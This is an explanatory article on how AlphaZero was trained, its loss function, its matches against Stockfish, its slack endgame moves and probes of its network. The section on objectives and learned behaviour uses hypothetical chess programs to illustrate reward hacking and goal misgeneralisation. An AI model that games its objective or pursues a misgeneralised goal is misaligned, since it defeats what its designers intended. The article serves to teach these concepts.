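# The gap between what an AI system is trained to do and what it learns: AlphaZero and other game-playing agents

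## How AlphaZero was trained, and how an objective and a learner can differ

Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training. Developers choose a training objective, which is a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as how close a system's predictions come to the truth. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve that quantity. The objective scores results but doesn't specify which skills, habits or goals the system learns in order to score well, so the system can end up doing things, welcome or unwelcome, that its developers never predicted or asked for.

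Games are convenient for studying how what a system learns can differ from what it was trained to do, because the rules are exact and the winner is clear. AlphaZero, a much-studied example, is a program from the London company DeepMind that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, first described it. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, also by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gave the full account in the journal *Science* in December 2018.

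Since the 1950s, chess programs have had the same two parts: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function that scores how good each position is. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Stockfish, the champion engine that DeepMind chose as AlphaZero's opponent, used an evaluation function that people had designed by hand. The 2016 version added up weighted features of the position, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero kept both parts but replaced the hand-built evaluation with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

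In the preprint, Silver and colleagues list what the designers supplied to AlphaZero: the rules of the game, an input and output format shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets the amount of random noise in the search) and a maximum game length. The list contains no human games, opening book or piece values.

### The training loop

The network takes a board position, s, and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move. In chess it covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal ones to zero. The value, v, estimates the game's expected outcome for the side to move, where a loss is −1, a draw is 0 and a win is +1. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

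AlphaZero then plays games against itself ("self-play"). It picks each move by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the policy and value to guide its exploration of possible continuations. During training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once. The search then includes the network's value in the running average for every move along the line, and uses the network's policy as the starting probabilities for the moves that come next.

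The words "Monte Carlo" are left over from older Go programs, which judged an unfinished position by playing fast, random games from it to the end. Silver and Hassabis (2017) call these games rollouts in *AlphaGo Zero*. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero descends from, dropped rollouts and relied on the network's value estimates, and AlphaZero does the same. When a simulated line reaches checkmate or a draw, the rules determine the score. Otherwise, the search depends on the network's estimates, which are close to worthless early in training.

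Which line a simulation follows depends on a formula that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give in full. For each move the search stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions to which the move has led. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = k × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

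and k is a constant. U is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so that in the long run Q decides.

In an invented example, a position has had 100 visits and k is 1.25. A natural developing move has P = 0.50, N = 70 and Q = 0.10. A bishop sacrifice has P = 0.05, N = 4 and Q = 0.25. The developing move's bonus is 1.25 × 0.50 × 10 / 71, or about 0.09, for a total of 0.19. The sacrifice's bonus is 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 / 5, or about 0.13, for a total of 0.38. The next simulation goes to the sacrifice, although the policy gave it a tenth of the developing move's probability. If the positions that follow it keep getting good values, it will accumulate visits.

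After 800 simulations, the program converts the visit counts into proportions, written π. A move with 480 of the 800 visits gets π = 0.6. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), an online copy of DeepMind's own pseudocode, shows how the program then chooses a move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, and after that it plays the most visited one. It also adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of every search, so that it occasionally tries even moves with a very low probability.

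When the game ends, the rules determine the final score z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches that score to every position of the game, from the point of view of the side to move. All of the winner's positions get +1, including those where the winner had just blundered, and all of the loser's get −1. The program stores each position as a triple (s, π, z).

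Meanwhile, a second process draws batches of 4,096 positions from the most recent million games and adjusts the parameters to move the network's outputs closer to the stored π and z. New games use the updated network, whose better estimates improve the search, which then produces better games to learn from. Silver and colleagues report in *Science* that training took 700,000 such steps, or about nine hours for chess. Five thousand of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games and 16 more trained the network. The chess run produced 44 million games, according to the preprint.

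### The loss, and one update worked through

The training objective is a formula called the loss, which the adjustment of the parameters makes as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Its symbols are these:

- z is the final score of the game, and v is the network's value for the position.
- π is the list of visit proportions from the search, and p is the network's list of move probabilities.
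- π·log p means: for each move, multiply its visit proportion by the logarithm of its probability, and add up the results.
- θ stands for all the parameters of the network, and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares.
- c is a small constant, 0.0001 in the pseudocode.

The first term, (z − v)², is a squared error, which is zero when the value matches the final score and grows quickly as the difference between them increases. The middle term, including its minus sign, is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term keeps the parameters small, which is a common way to help prevent a network from fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

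In another invented position, White is to move and is a bishop down. The network's value estimate is fairly pessimistic, at v = −0.4. White wins, so z = +1 and the squared error is (1 − (−0.4))² = 1.4² = 1.96. The slope of this term with respect to v is −2 × (z − v) = −2.8. This is negative, so the error falls as v rises, and the update pushes v up. The change is small, because the step size is small and the same update must also fit 4,095 other positions. A draw would have given an error of 0.16 and a smaller push up, towards 0. A loss would have given an error of 0.36 and a push down.

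One game is weak evidence of a position's value because the winner may only have been lucky. Over many games, the updates from individual results average out. Suppose sides in positions like this one win half of their games, draw 30% and lose 20%. The average score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is also the value of v that minimises the average squared error. The network's value therefore tends towards the expected outcome, given how the program currently plays.

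The policy learns from the same position. If the search gave three moves visit proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network had given them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the cross-entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 1.29. Its minimum is about 0.90, reached when the network's probabilities match the search proportions. The update raises the first move's probability and lowers the other two.

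A better guess about a position changes how the program plays by changing the next search. In a later game, the program may reach a position where White could give up a bishop to arrive at something like the position above. Because the value of that position has risen, the sacrifice now has a higher Q. It gets more visits and a larger share of π, and the policy then learns to propose it sooner, without any step that counts the pieces.

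### What the loss leaves out

The formula has no term for material (the total value of a side's pieces), style, or the speed or margin of a win. A player who loses a queen and checkmates on move 90 earns the same +1 as one who wins cleanly in 25 moves.

The omission has visible effects. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, point out that programs trained in this way, though superhuman in most respects, often play clearly inferior moves once victory is assured, because such moves carry no penalty. These "slack moves" occasionally lose the advantage. To study the problem, they used a small game with two kings on a 3 by 9 board, in which each side tries to capture the other king or reach the far edge. They trained one set of agents on only the result (−1, 0 or +1) and tested them against a perfect player. These agents took a long time to stop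 playing moves that ran out the clock, and even after training they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. Agents whose reward also favoured quick wins soon played perfectly. The mechanism is the same in AlphaZero, though a game this small cannot show how much AlphaZero delayed its wins in chess.

Training still put some pressure on AlphaZero to win quickly, though only indirectly. Chess has a draw rule for 50 moves without progress, and AlphaZero's designers also scored any training game that ran past the maximum length as a draw (512 moves in the pseudocode, counting each side's separately). Delaying a win for too long could therefore reduce the score to 0. A longer game also gives a player who sometimes errs more chances to make a mistake that worsens the result, z. Developers who want a stronger preference for quick wins have to add it to the system. Leela Chess Zero, an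 open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was later given an extra network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, according to *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), an analysis of the program's endgame play.

Because v estimates the average of z, it is 0 both for a dead-drawn position and for a risky one in which each side wins half the time. The loss does not favour the safe position over the risky one.

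### Where winning comes in

The loss trains AlphaZero's network to predict the final score and which moves the search will favour. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, had a training stage that adjusted the policy directly towards winning games rather than towards predictive accuracy (Silver, 2016). AlphaZero has no such stage. It also lacks AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network beat the current best one in more than 55% of their test games before being used for self-play. AlphaZero uses the latest network for self-play, whether or not it wins more.

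The preference for winning comes from two other places. The rules score checkmate as +1, and the search prefers moves with a high Q. If the search preferred moves with a low Q and nothing else changed, both sides would play to lose. The loss function would be the same, the value would still learn to predict results, and the policy would still learn to imitate the search, but training would produce an expert at losing. The program's eventual behaviour therefore depends on the loss function, the scoring and the search together.

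*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes AlphaZero's combination of search and training in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from the results of their actions. The search provides policy improvement, because its choices are usually better than the network's raw suggestions. Training the value on the resulting games provides policy evaluation, an estimate of how well the improved play does. The two steps alternate. The paper also notes that training gets a new π from every position but only one z from a whole game, which can slow the learning of the value.

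AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. Silver and colleagues measured a rating of 5,185 when the system also used search. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale corresponds to winning about three games in four.

In *Science*, Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero "estimates and optimizes the expected outcome". This fairly describes the whole training loop and is consistent with a loss made up of predictions. But "trained to win" and "trained to predict who wins" mean different things, and it matters which part of the system each phrase describes.

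### Objective, intention and learned behaviour

The gap between what people ask for and what they get has three parts worth keeping separate. The intended goal is what the designers want done, whether or not they have managed to express it. For AlphaZero this was, roughly, to play these games at a superhuman level. The specification is the attempt to express that goal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a system precisely what its designers want from it. Here it covers everything the designers fix in advance for that purpose: the loss, the scoring of results, the rules, the permitted actions and the situations that come up in training. AlphaZero's training situations were all games against itself. Learned behaviour is what the trained system does, including in situations that never came up in training.

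Learned behaviour can be unforeseen (the designers did not predict it) and it can be unwanted (they would reject it on seeing it), and either can occur without the other. Nobody programmed AlphaZero to give up pieces for long-term advantage, but the habit delighted chess players. Anyone who reads the loss function can predict slack moves, but someone who wants a crisp finish will still dislike them.

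A gap in the specification is not harmful in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, argues that whether an omission in any specification is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. AlphaZero's loss omits almost everything that chess books teach, yet the program plays superbly. A gap can cause harm in three ways.

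The specification may be faulty. If DeepMind had scored games by the number of pieces captured, a program could have learned to score well by capturing pawns while its own king was being checkmated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. Exploiting such a flaw is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

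A system may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose that in every training game the winner also finished with more pieces. A program could then learn to accumulate pieces rather than to win, and still score perfectly in training. It could go on skilfully accumulating pieces even in positions where only a sacrifice wins. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

A program may also play badly because it lacks competence, which is a capability failure. For example, it might meet an unfamiliar kind of endgame and move its pieces back and forth, without pursuing any wrong goal that anyone can detect.

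Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between a faulty specification and a wrongly learned goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes both problems to the specification. In specification gaming, the specification is incorrect. In goal misgeneralisation, it is incomplete, so several goals fit the training data equally well and differ only on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that misgeneralisation can occur even when the goal is specified perfectly, and attributes it to training on a limited amount of data. Much of this disagreement is about what "specification" means. In the material-hoarding example, the reward was correct under either meaning, which distinguishes the case from specification gaming. If "specification" means only the reward, the fault lies elsewhere. If it also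 includes the training situations, as it does here, the specification is at fault because it failed to separate two goals that it should have separated.

The two can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes: designers may give a system an imperfect goal, which it then generalises badly. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises against automatically blaming the objective when something goes wrong. The failure may lie in the specification, what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or some interaction of these. Checking the chess examples means observing whether the program still scores well by the measure it was trained on and whether it plays skilfully. The program that grabs pawns scores well. The one that hoards material plays skilfully but loses games, and the one that is lost in the endgame neither scores well nor plays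 skilfully.

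## AlphaZero's piece sacrifices against Stockfish

Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded keeping pieces, and in some of its best-known games against Stockfish it gave them up, which chess players call a sacrifice. Human players sacrifice most confidently when they can calculate how they will win the material back or force checkmate. In some of AlphaZero's games, the benefit came so many moves later that no player could have calculated it in advance. How much these games prove depends partly on whether Stockfish was playing at full strength, which it probably wasn't in 2017.

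### The 2017 match and the complaints about it

AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in the first match, which DeepMind ran for its 2017 preprint. Silver and colleagues report that 25 of the wins came with the white pieces, which move first. Both programs had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 gigabyte of hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already examined. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips.

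Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to most of these settings in comments that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version of Stockfish used was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, with far too little hash memory for that number. Romstad expected that a match under more normal conditions would have produced many more draws, but he also thought AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

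Stockfish also had no opening book, a stored library of good first moves that engines normally use. Klein reports in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" and pointed to the missing book, though he didn't think a book would have changed who won. Larry Kaufman, a consultant on the rival engine Komodo, noted that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book during training.

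Other complaints concerned hardware and openness. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported an analysis by Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate games during the four hours of training it took to overtake Stockfish, a time that news coverage had emphasized. One chip would have needed about two years. DeepMind had published only ten games from the match, all AlphaZero wins. Camacho Collados argued that a scientific paper should also show examples of a system's weaknesses.

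### How the 2018 tests answered them

A year later, the full paper in *Science* reported a much larger match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe the new conditions in *AlphaZero* (2018), the article DeepMind published alongside the paper. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) adds details of Stockfish's memory.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
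| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, counting a draw as half | 64% | 57.45% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Stockfish could now manage its own time and use endgame tablebases, which record the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. McGourty (2018) notes in *AlphaZero really is that good* that this was a configuration from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition between chess programs.

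DeepMind ran further matches to deal with the remaining complaints. AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish, won a match from opening positions that the championship had used, and beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of its games as White, but not enough to win the match.

In another set of matches, AlphaZero got less time than Stockfish. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time and lost only when DeepMind cut that to a thirtieth. Giving a program a tenth of the time is much like running it on a machine that is ten times slower, so the disputed hardware advantage would have had to be more than tenfold to explain the result. Silver and colleagues say that one of AlphaZero's chips was roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card, although the two designs are not directly comparable. These matches don't address the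 complaint about the cost of training, which was far more than Stockfish's volunteers could afford.

DeepMind also released 210 of the new games against Stockfish, including draws and losses.

Romstad was right about the draws. Their share rose from 72% to 84% in the second match, and AlphaZero's lead shrank. DeepMind was using an updated version of AlphaZero, so the settings may not explain the whole change, but the 2017 score probably exaggerated the difference in strength. AlphaZero still won the second match, which settled the critics' doubts about which program was stronger.

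### Why the two programs ranked moves differently

Beginners learn to count material with a simple scale. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Stockfish 8 used a far more refined version of the same idea. Its evaluation was a weighted sum:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a number describing one feature of the position, such as the difference in material or the safety of a king. Each w is a weight that determines how much the feature counts. Stockfish's developers chose the features by hand and set the weights using both human judgement and automatic tuning.

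Material was only one of many features in Stockfish's evaluation. Stockfish gave pieces different values in the middle of the game and near the end, and it had separate terms for mobility, trapped pieces and the advantage of owning both bishops. But it combined these features in a weighted sum, so each added its own amount regardless of the others. An unusual combination of pawns, king and rooks might make a knight nearly useless, but the sum could reflect this only if somebody had thought of a feature that captured the combination.

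AlphaZero's value network learns to estimate the final result from the whole board, without a list of fixed piece values, so a knight can raise the estimate a lot in one position and barely at all in another.

Suppose White can either win a pawn safely or give up a knight to draw Black's king into the open.

| | Win the pawn | Give up the knight |
|---|---|---|
| Material | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Activity of the pieces | +0.1 | +0.6 |
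| Danger to the enemy king | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| **Weighted sum** | **+1.1** | **−1.5** |
| Results from similar positions | 30% wins, 60% draws, 10% losses | 55% wins, 25% draws, 20% losses |
| **Average result** | **+0.20** | **+0.35** |

The weighted sum is much higher for the pawn, because the exposed king adds far less to White's score than the lost knight subtracts. A network that has learned the average results rates the sacrifice higher, even though the sacrifice loses more often, because the network's value only has to match the average result.

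Stockfish combined its evaluation with a search ahead, examining about 60 million positions per second to AlphaZero's 60,000. If its search reached the point where White regained the knight, its evaluation there would include that gain, and Stockfish would also rate the sacrifice as good. The two programs' assessments differ most when the benefit of a sacrifice comes later than Stockfish's search can reach.

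Some of Stockfish's shortcuts made this worse. Its developers trusted the weighted sum only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, so the search first played out any exchanges. That works well when a sacrifice leads straight to a series of captures, but after a long-term sacrifice the board may be quiet with one side a piece short. Stockfish also saved time by abandoning lines that looked too poor to recover, and some of its rules for doing this used the value of captured pieces.

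The two searches also handled evaluation errors differently. Stockfish scored the current position using the evaluation at the end of the line in which both sides played the best available moves, so a single badly wrong evaluation could decide its move. AlphaZero averaged the evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest in the preprint that this lets errors cancel out. They offer this as a possible explanation for AlphaZero's strength but did not test it separately.

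### A knight left to be taken

The last of the ten games in the preprint is a clear example of a long-term sacrifice. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn on move 7 and did not win it back. By move 15, one of its knights was deep in Black's position, next to the king.

On move 18 Stockfish pushed a pawn that cut off the knight's protection. AlphaZero left the knight where it was and brought a rook to the centre. Stockfish's king then captured the knight. On the beginner's scale, AlphaZero was now 4 points behind and had no immediate way to win them back.

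AlphaZero's advantages in return for the material were hard to count. Black's king had moved in front of its own pawns, to the edge of the board. Black's remaining knight stayed on its starting square until move 36, and the rook in the corner beside it never moved. These two pieces are worth 8 points in a material count, but they did very little for most of the game. Nearly all of White's pieces were in play.

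AlphaZero did not rush to attack. On move 25 its queen gave check from the edge of the board, and on the next move the queen retreated into White's own corner. There it stood behind a bishop on the long diagonal to Black's unmoved rook and also controlled the open file at the edge of the board, although the retreat looks like a wasted move. Stockfish's queen took another pawn on move 30, which left AlphaZero 5 points behind.

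Players usually advise the side with less material to avoid exchanges, because each one makes the missing piece matter more. AlphaZero exchanged both bishops and a rook while it was behind, then moved its queen into the middle of Black's position. When Black's knight finally came out, AlphaZero attacked it with a rook while it stood in front of Black's queen. In the captures that followed, AlphaZero gave up its queen but took Black's queen and the unmoved rook.

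That was move 39, twenty moves after AlphaZero had left the knight to be taken. AlphaZero now had a rook and three pawns against a knight and five pawns, which is 8 points each on the beginner's scale, and it went on to win.

The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of the 2017 games, Stockfish detected no problem for about 20 moves, and then its position got worse very quickly.

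DeepMind chose this game as an example from the match with the disputed settings. It shows that AlphaZero would make such a sacrifice and that it worked against Stockfish as it was playing that day. A stronger opponent might have defended better, but AlphaZero kept making long-term sacrifices in the 2018 match, when Stockfish had better settings. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in a single attack from that match, which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, described as "like chess from another planet", according to McGourty.

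### How unusual its style was

Silver and colleagues write in *Science* that AlphaZero made such sacrifices "in several games". They don't say how often, and since 84% of the games in the main match were draws, a selection of its most exciting wins can't show how it usually played.

Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer*. Sadler describes pieces that "swarm around the opponent's king", and says that AlphaZero imposed this style across a wide range of openings. It kept its own pieces mobile and restricted its opponent's. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, also thought that it prioritised piece activity over material. In an editorial for *Science*, which ChessBase quotes, Kasparov recalled that most people had instead expected machines to produce endless dry manoeuvring and many draws.

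Much of AlphaZero's chess was conventional. Without any human games to copy, it found common human openings and familiar ideas about pawn structure and king safety. By the end of training, the opening it played most often against itself was the Berlin Defence, which Vladimir Kramnik had used against Kasparov in 2000. AlphaZero differed from human experts mainly in how much it valued pieces.

The same training produced unusual play in shogi, where AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest shogi players, said that this looked perilous to a human but that AlphaZero remained in control.

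There is also some evidence that the style comes from the training method rather than from chance in one training run. Chess fans noticed that AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, both tended to push a single pawn far forward to cramp the opponent, which they had learned to do separately.

### Move 37

DeepMind had already seen something similar in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game became famous. Silver and colleagues call it one of several inventive winning moves and say it "overturned hundreds of years of thinking". Before the match, Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he concluded, "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

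This testimony shows that the move surprised an expert, but it doesn't show that the move decided the game. Still, players at every level, including Lee, have since studied the move seriously.

AlphaGo's Move 37 had a different origin from AlphaZero's sacrifices. AlphaGo first learned from human games, from which it could pick up human habits, and DeepMind later trained it to win. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it had no human habits to overcome when it departed from human practice. In both cases, the designers defined what counted as a win and left the choice of moves to training.

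### Why the designers left the means open

Stockfish's developers had spent years trying to describe good chess in a formula. This is hard because the right time to give up a knight, for example, depends on nearly everything else on the board. A strong player can judge many such positions without being able to state a rule that covers them all. Recognising checkmate, by contrast, takes only a few lines of code.

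DeepMind therefore specified the result and let training find the moves, which allowed AlphaZero to become stronger than its designers could have made it by hand. DeepMind didn't know exactly when a sacrifice works, so it couldn't program that knowledge directly. A reward for keeping pieces would have trained AlphaZero to follow a rule that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong. Kasparov wrote in the editorial that programs usually reflect the "priorities and prejudices of programmers", and AlphaZero was built with fewer of these.

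A drawback of this freedom is that even the designers may not know why the system plays well. McGourty notes that the *Science* paper says only that AlphaZero "may" make up for its slower search by concentrating on the most promising moves.

AlphaZero's designers wanted superhuman chess and got it, so inventing strategies nobody asked for did not make the system misaligned. Nobody asked for its ordinary moves either, including the openings it shares with human players. If every unrequested move counted as misalignment, the term would cover all of AlphaZero's play and would no longer distinguish behavior that people have reason to worry about.

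A weaker version of the argument holds up better. People who had read AlphaZero's objective still could not predict how it would play, and they welcomed the results only after seeing them. They were lucky that a chess piece has no value apart from its effect on the result, so an objective that ignores pieces leaves out nothing anyone cares about. In another task, a system could get a better score by giving up something that people value for its own sake.

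### Slack moves in won games

Most users would like a chess program with a winning position to finish the game cleanly, without the "slack moves" that Schmidt and colleagues studied. AlphaZero's objective leaves this preference out.

Leela Chess Zero had an odd version of the problem in 2018, when its developers had just connected it to endgame tablebases. It could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but it could not yet use the data that helps a program make progress towards the win. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes how Leela might have a large advantage with seven pieces on the board and estimate its chance of winning at 99%. It would then give away material to reach a six-piece position, because the tablebase listed that position as a certain win.

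The giveaway raised Leela's own evaluation from 99% to 100%, but to anyone watching, it made an easy win harder. Leela still had to find most of the winning moves itself, and the developers say that the missing information often led to weird endgames and even to losing play.

This giveaway came from the same reasoning as AlphaZero's sacrifices, since both programs compare expected results and attach no separate value to pieces. Players admire such a move when the estimate correctly reflects a long-term advantage, but find it absurd when the difference is a single percentage point that the program may not be able to use.

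In May 2020 Leela's developers added support for an extra output, which they called "moves left". *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists several possible uses. The search could use it to favor shorter routes to a win, which the developers hoped would reduce "shuffling", their word for aimless moves in won positions. If Leela's self-play training games followed the same preference, its network might learn to avoid shuffling even without help from the search. The prediction could also help Leela manage its time or inform human users.

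The new output only predicts how long a game will last. The preference for ending it sooner comes from the rule that the developers add to the search. Suppose two moves both have an expected result of 0.99, and the network predicts 12 more moves after one and 60 after the other. A search that uses only the expected result rates them equally, but one that also uses the predicted length picks the move with the shorter predicted game. The developers have to keep this preference weak, or Leela might choose a quick and risky attack over a slow but certain win.

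Schmidt and colleagues had put the preference for quick wins into the reward. Leela's developers left the score for winning unchanged and added a second prediction for the search to use. In both cases, someone first had to notice that the program's measure of a good result left out something people wanted, and then decide how much it should count.

### What players and engines took from AlphaZero

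In December 2017, Doggers asked leading grandmasters whether access to AlphaZero would change how they prepared, and they disagreed. Vachier-Lagrave expected opening theory to change and valued exclusive access at seven figures. Sergey Karjakin would have paid $100,000 that day. Nakamura expected very little difference, and Fabiano Caruana thought AlphaZero would advance chess knowledge only a bit, since players still have to find good moves themselves at the board.

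AlphaZero's first direct uses were in teaching and commentary. DeepMind supplied analysis from AlphaZero during the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Caruana, and Sadler and Regan's book explained its ideas to ordinary players. Regan thought AlphaZero could be a powerful teaching tool, and Kasparov saw its games as a source of new knowledge for people.

Romstad doubted that AlphaZero would have much effect on players soon, because they couldn't buy suitable hardware at a reasonable price. Romstad also feared that hobbyists would no longer be able to build competitive engines, but saw one possible solution, which was for volunteers to pool their computers in an open-source project. Leela's supporters did this by donating computing time to generate training games, and by 2020 Leela had passed AlphaZero's published strength, according to *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021).

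Stockfish changed more gradually. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that ordinary processors can run quickly, a design that shogi programmers had introduced. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the old evaluation calculated a score from chess concepts that experts had written down, while the network started from basic information about the board. The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth. For a time users could choose either method, but the network was clearly better, and the release notes for Stockfish 12 attribute a jump in playing strength to it.

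The developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in 2024, with Stockfish 16.1, but they did not adopt AlphaZero's search method. Stockfish still searches an enormous number of positions, assuming best play by both sides, and now scores them with a learned evaluation. This combination has kept it ahead of Leela, which it beat 57.5 to 42.5 in the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship (Lichess, 2025).

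By 2026 the development of Stockfish and of AlphaZero-style programs had partly merged. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela, a program built on AlphaZero's design. Much of how Stockfish evaluates positions is therefore now learned from a successor to the program that beat it. The developers still choose which features of the board the network receives, including certain pairs of pawns, but they no longer set the value of a knight by hand.

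## Chess concepts found inside AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero learned chess without being given piece values or human games, but it could still have worked out much of what chess books teach. Its moves alone can't show whether it did, because two players may choose the same move for different reasons. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it calculates between receiving the board position and producing its policy and value. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers of 16,384 activations each, and none of them is labeled.

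In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; revised version in *PNAS*, 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the network's activations for concepts that human players use. Most of the team worked at DeepMind and Google, and it included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. Earlier studies had found human concepts in networks that label photographs or process language, but those networks may have got the concepts from the human data they were trained on, whereas AlphaZero had learned only from its own games.

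### How a probe works

Here, a concept is any rule that turns a chess position into a number. For example, one rule gives 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if not, and another scores mobility on a scale. McGrath and colleagues took some concepts from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8 and programmed 116 more, including pins, forks and features of the pawn structure.

They ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. Then they trained probes, which are simple formulas that try to calculate a concept's number from the activations of one layer:

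estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + b

Each z is an activation, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. Training the probe on up to 100,000 positions sets the weights so that its estimates come close to the right answers, and a penalty on large weights pushes most weights to zero. AlphaZero's parameters stay fixed. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability.

The formula has to be simple because a more powerful probe could learn to compute mobility from the locations of the pieces, and we would then learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success.

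The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 other positions. For concepts measured on a scale, they scored the probe by r², which compares its squared errors with those from always guessing the average. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe's is 1, then r² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0.

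McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved during training. The scores show when information about a concept becomes readable and in which layer. For comparison, the team also probed the raw board input and an untrained network, and trained probes to predict random numbers. A high score is meaningful only if it exceeds the scores from these controls, since a probe can read some concepts directly from the board input.

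### What the probes found

One of the concepts was Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its handwritten knowledge. Once training had reached 64,000 of its million steps, McGrath and colleagues' probes could predict this score from the network's tenth layer with an r² above 0.75. Before about 16,000 steps, the probes did very badly. Starting at around 32,000 steps, many other concepts became much easier to read from the network, and a second training run gave very similar results.

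The probes also did well at detecting specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen or faces checkmate on the next move. Representing the checkmate threat requires a little look-ahead, because the network has to account for the opponent's reply.

The probes did poorly on some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few concepts scored close to zero in every layer. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights partly caused these failures, because a board usually holds more pawns than other pieces and the relevant information may be spread over many activations.

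In well-trained networks, the probes could read Stockfish's material score better from the early layers than from the later ones, but a plain count of the difference in pieces became easier to read with depth. Stockfish's score adjusts that count for the position. AlphaZero's later layers may drop the adjustment or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Either would fit the games in which AlphaZero gave up pieces that Stockfish valued.

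McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probes' estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because Stockfish plays out exchanges before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

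### Material first, king safety later

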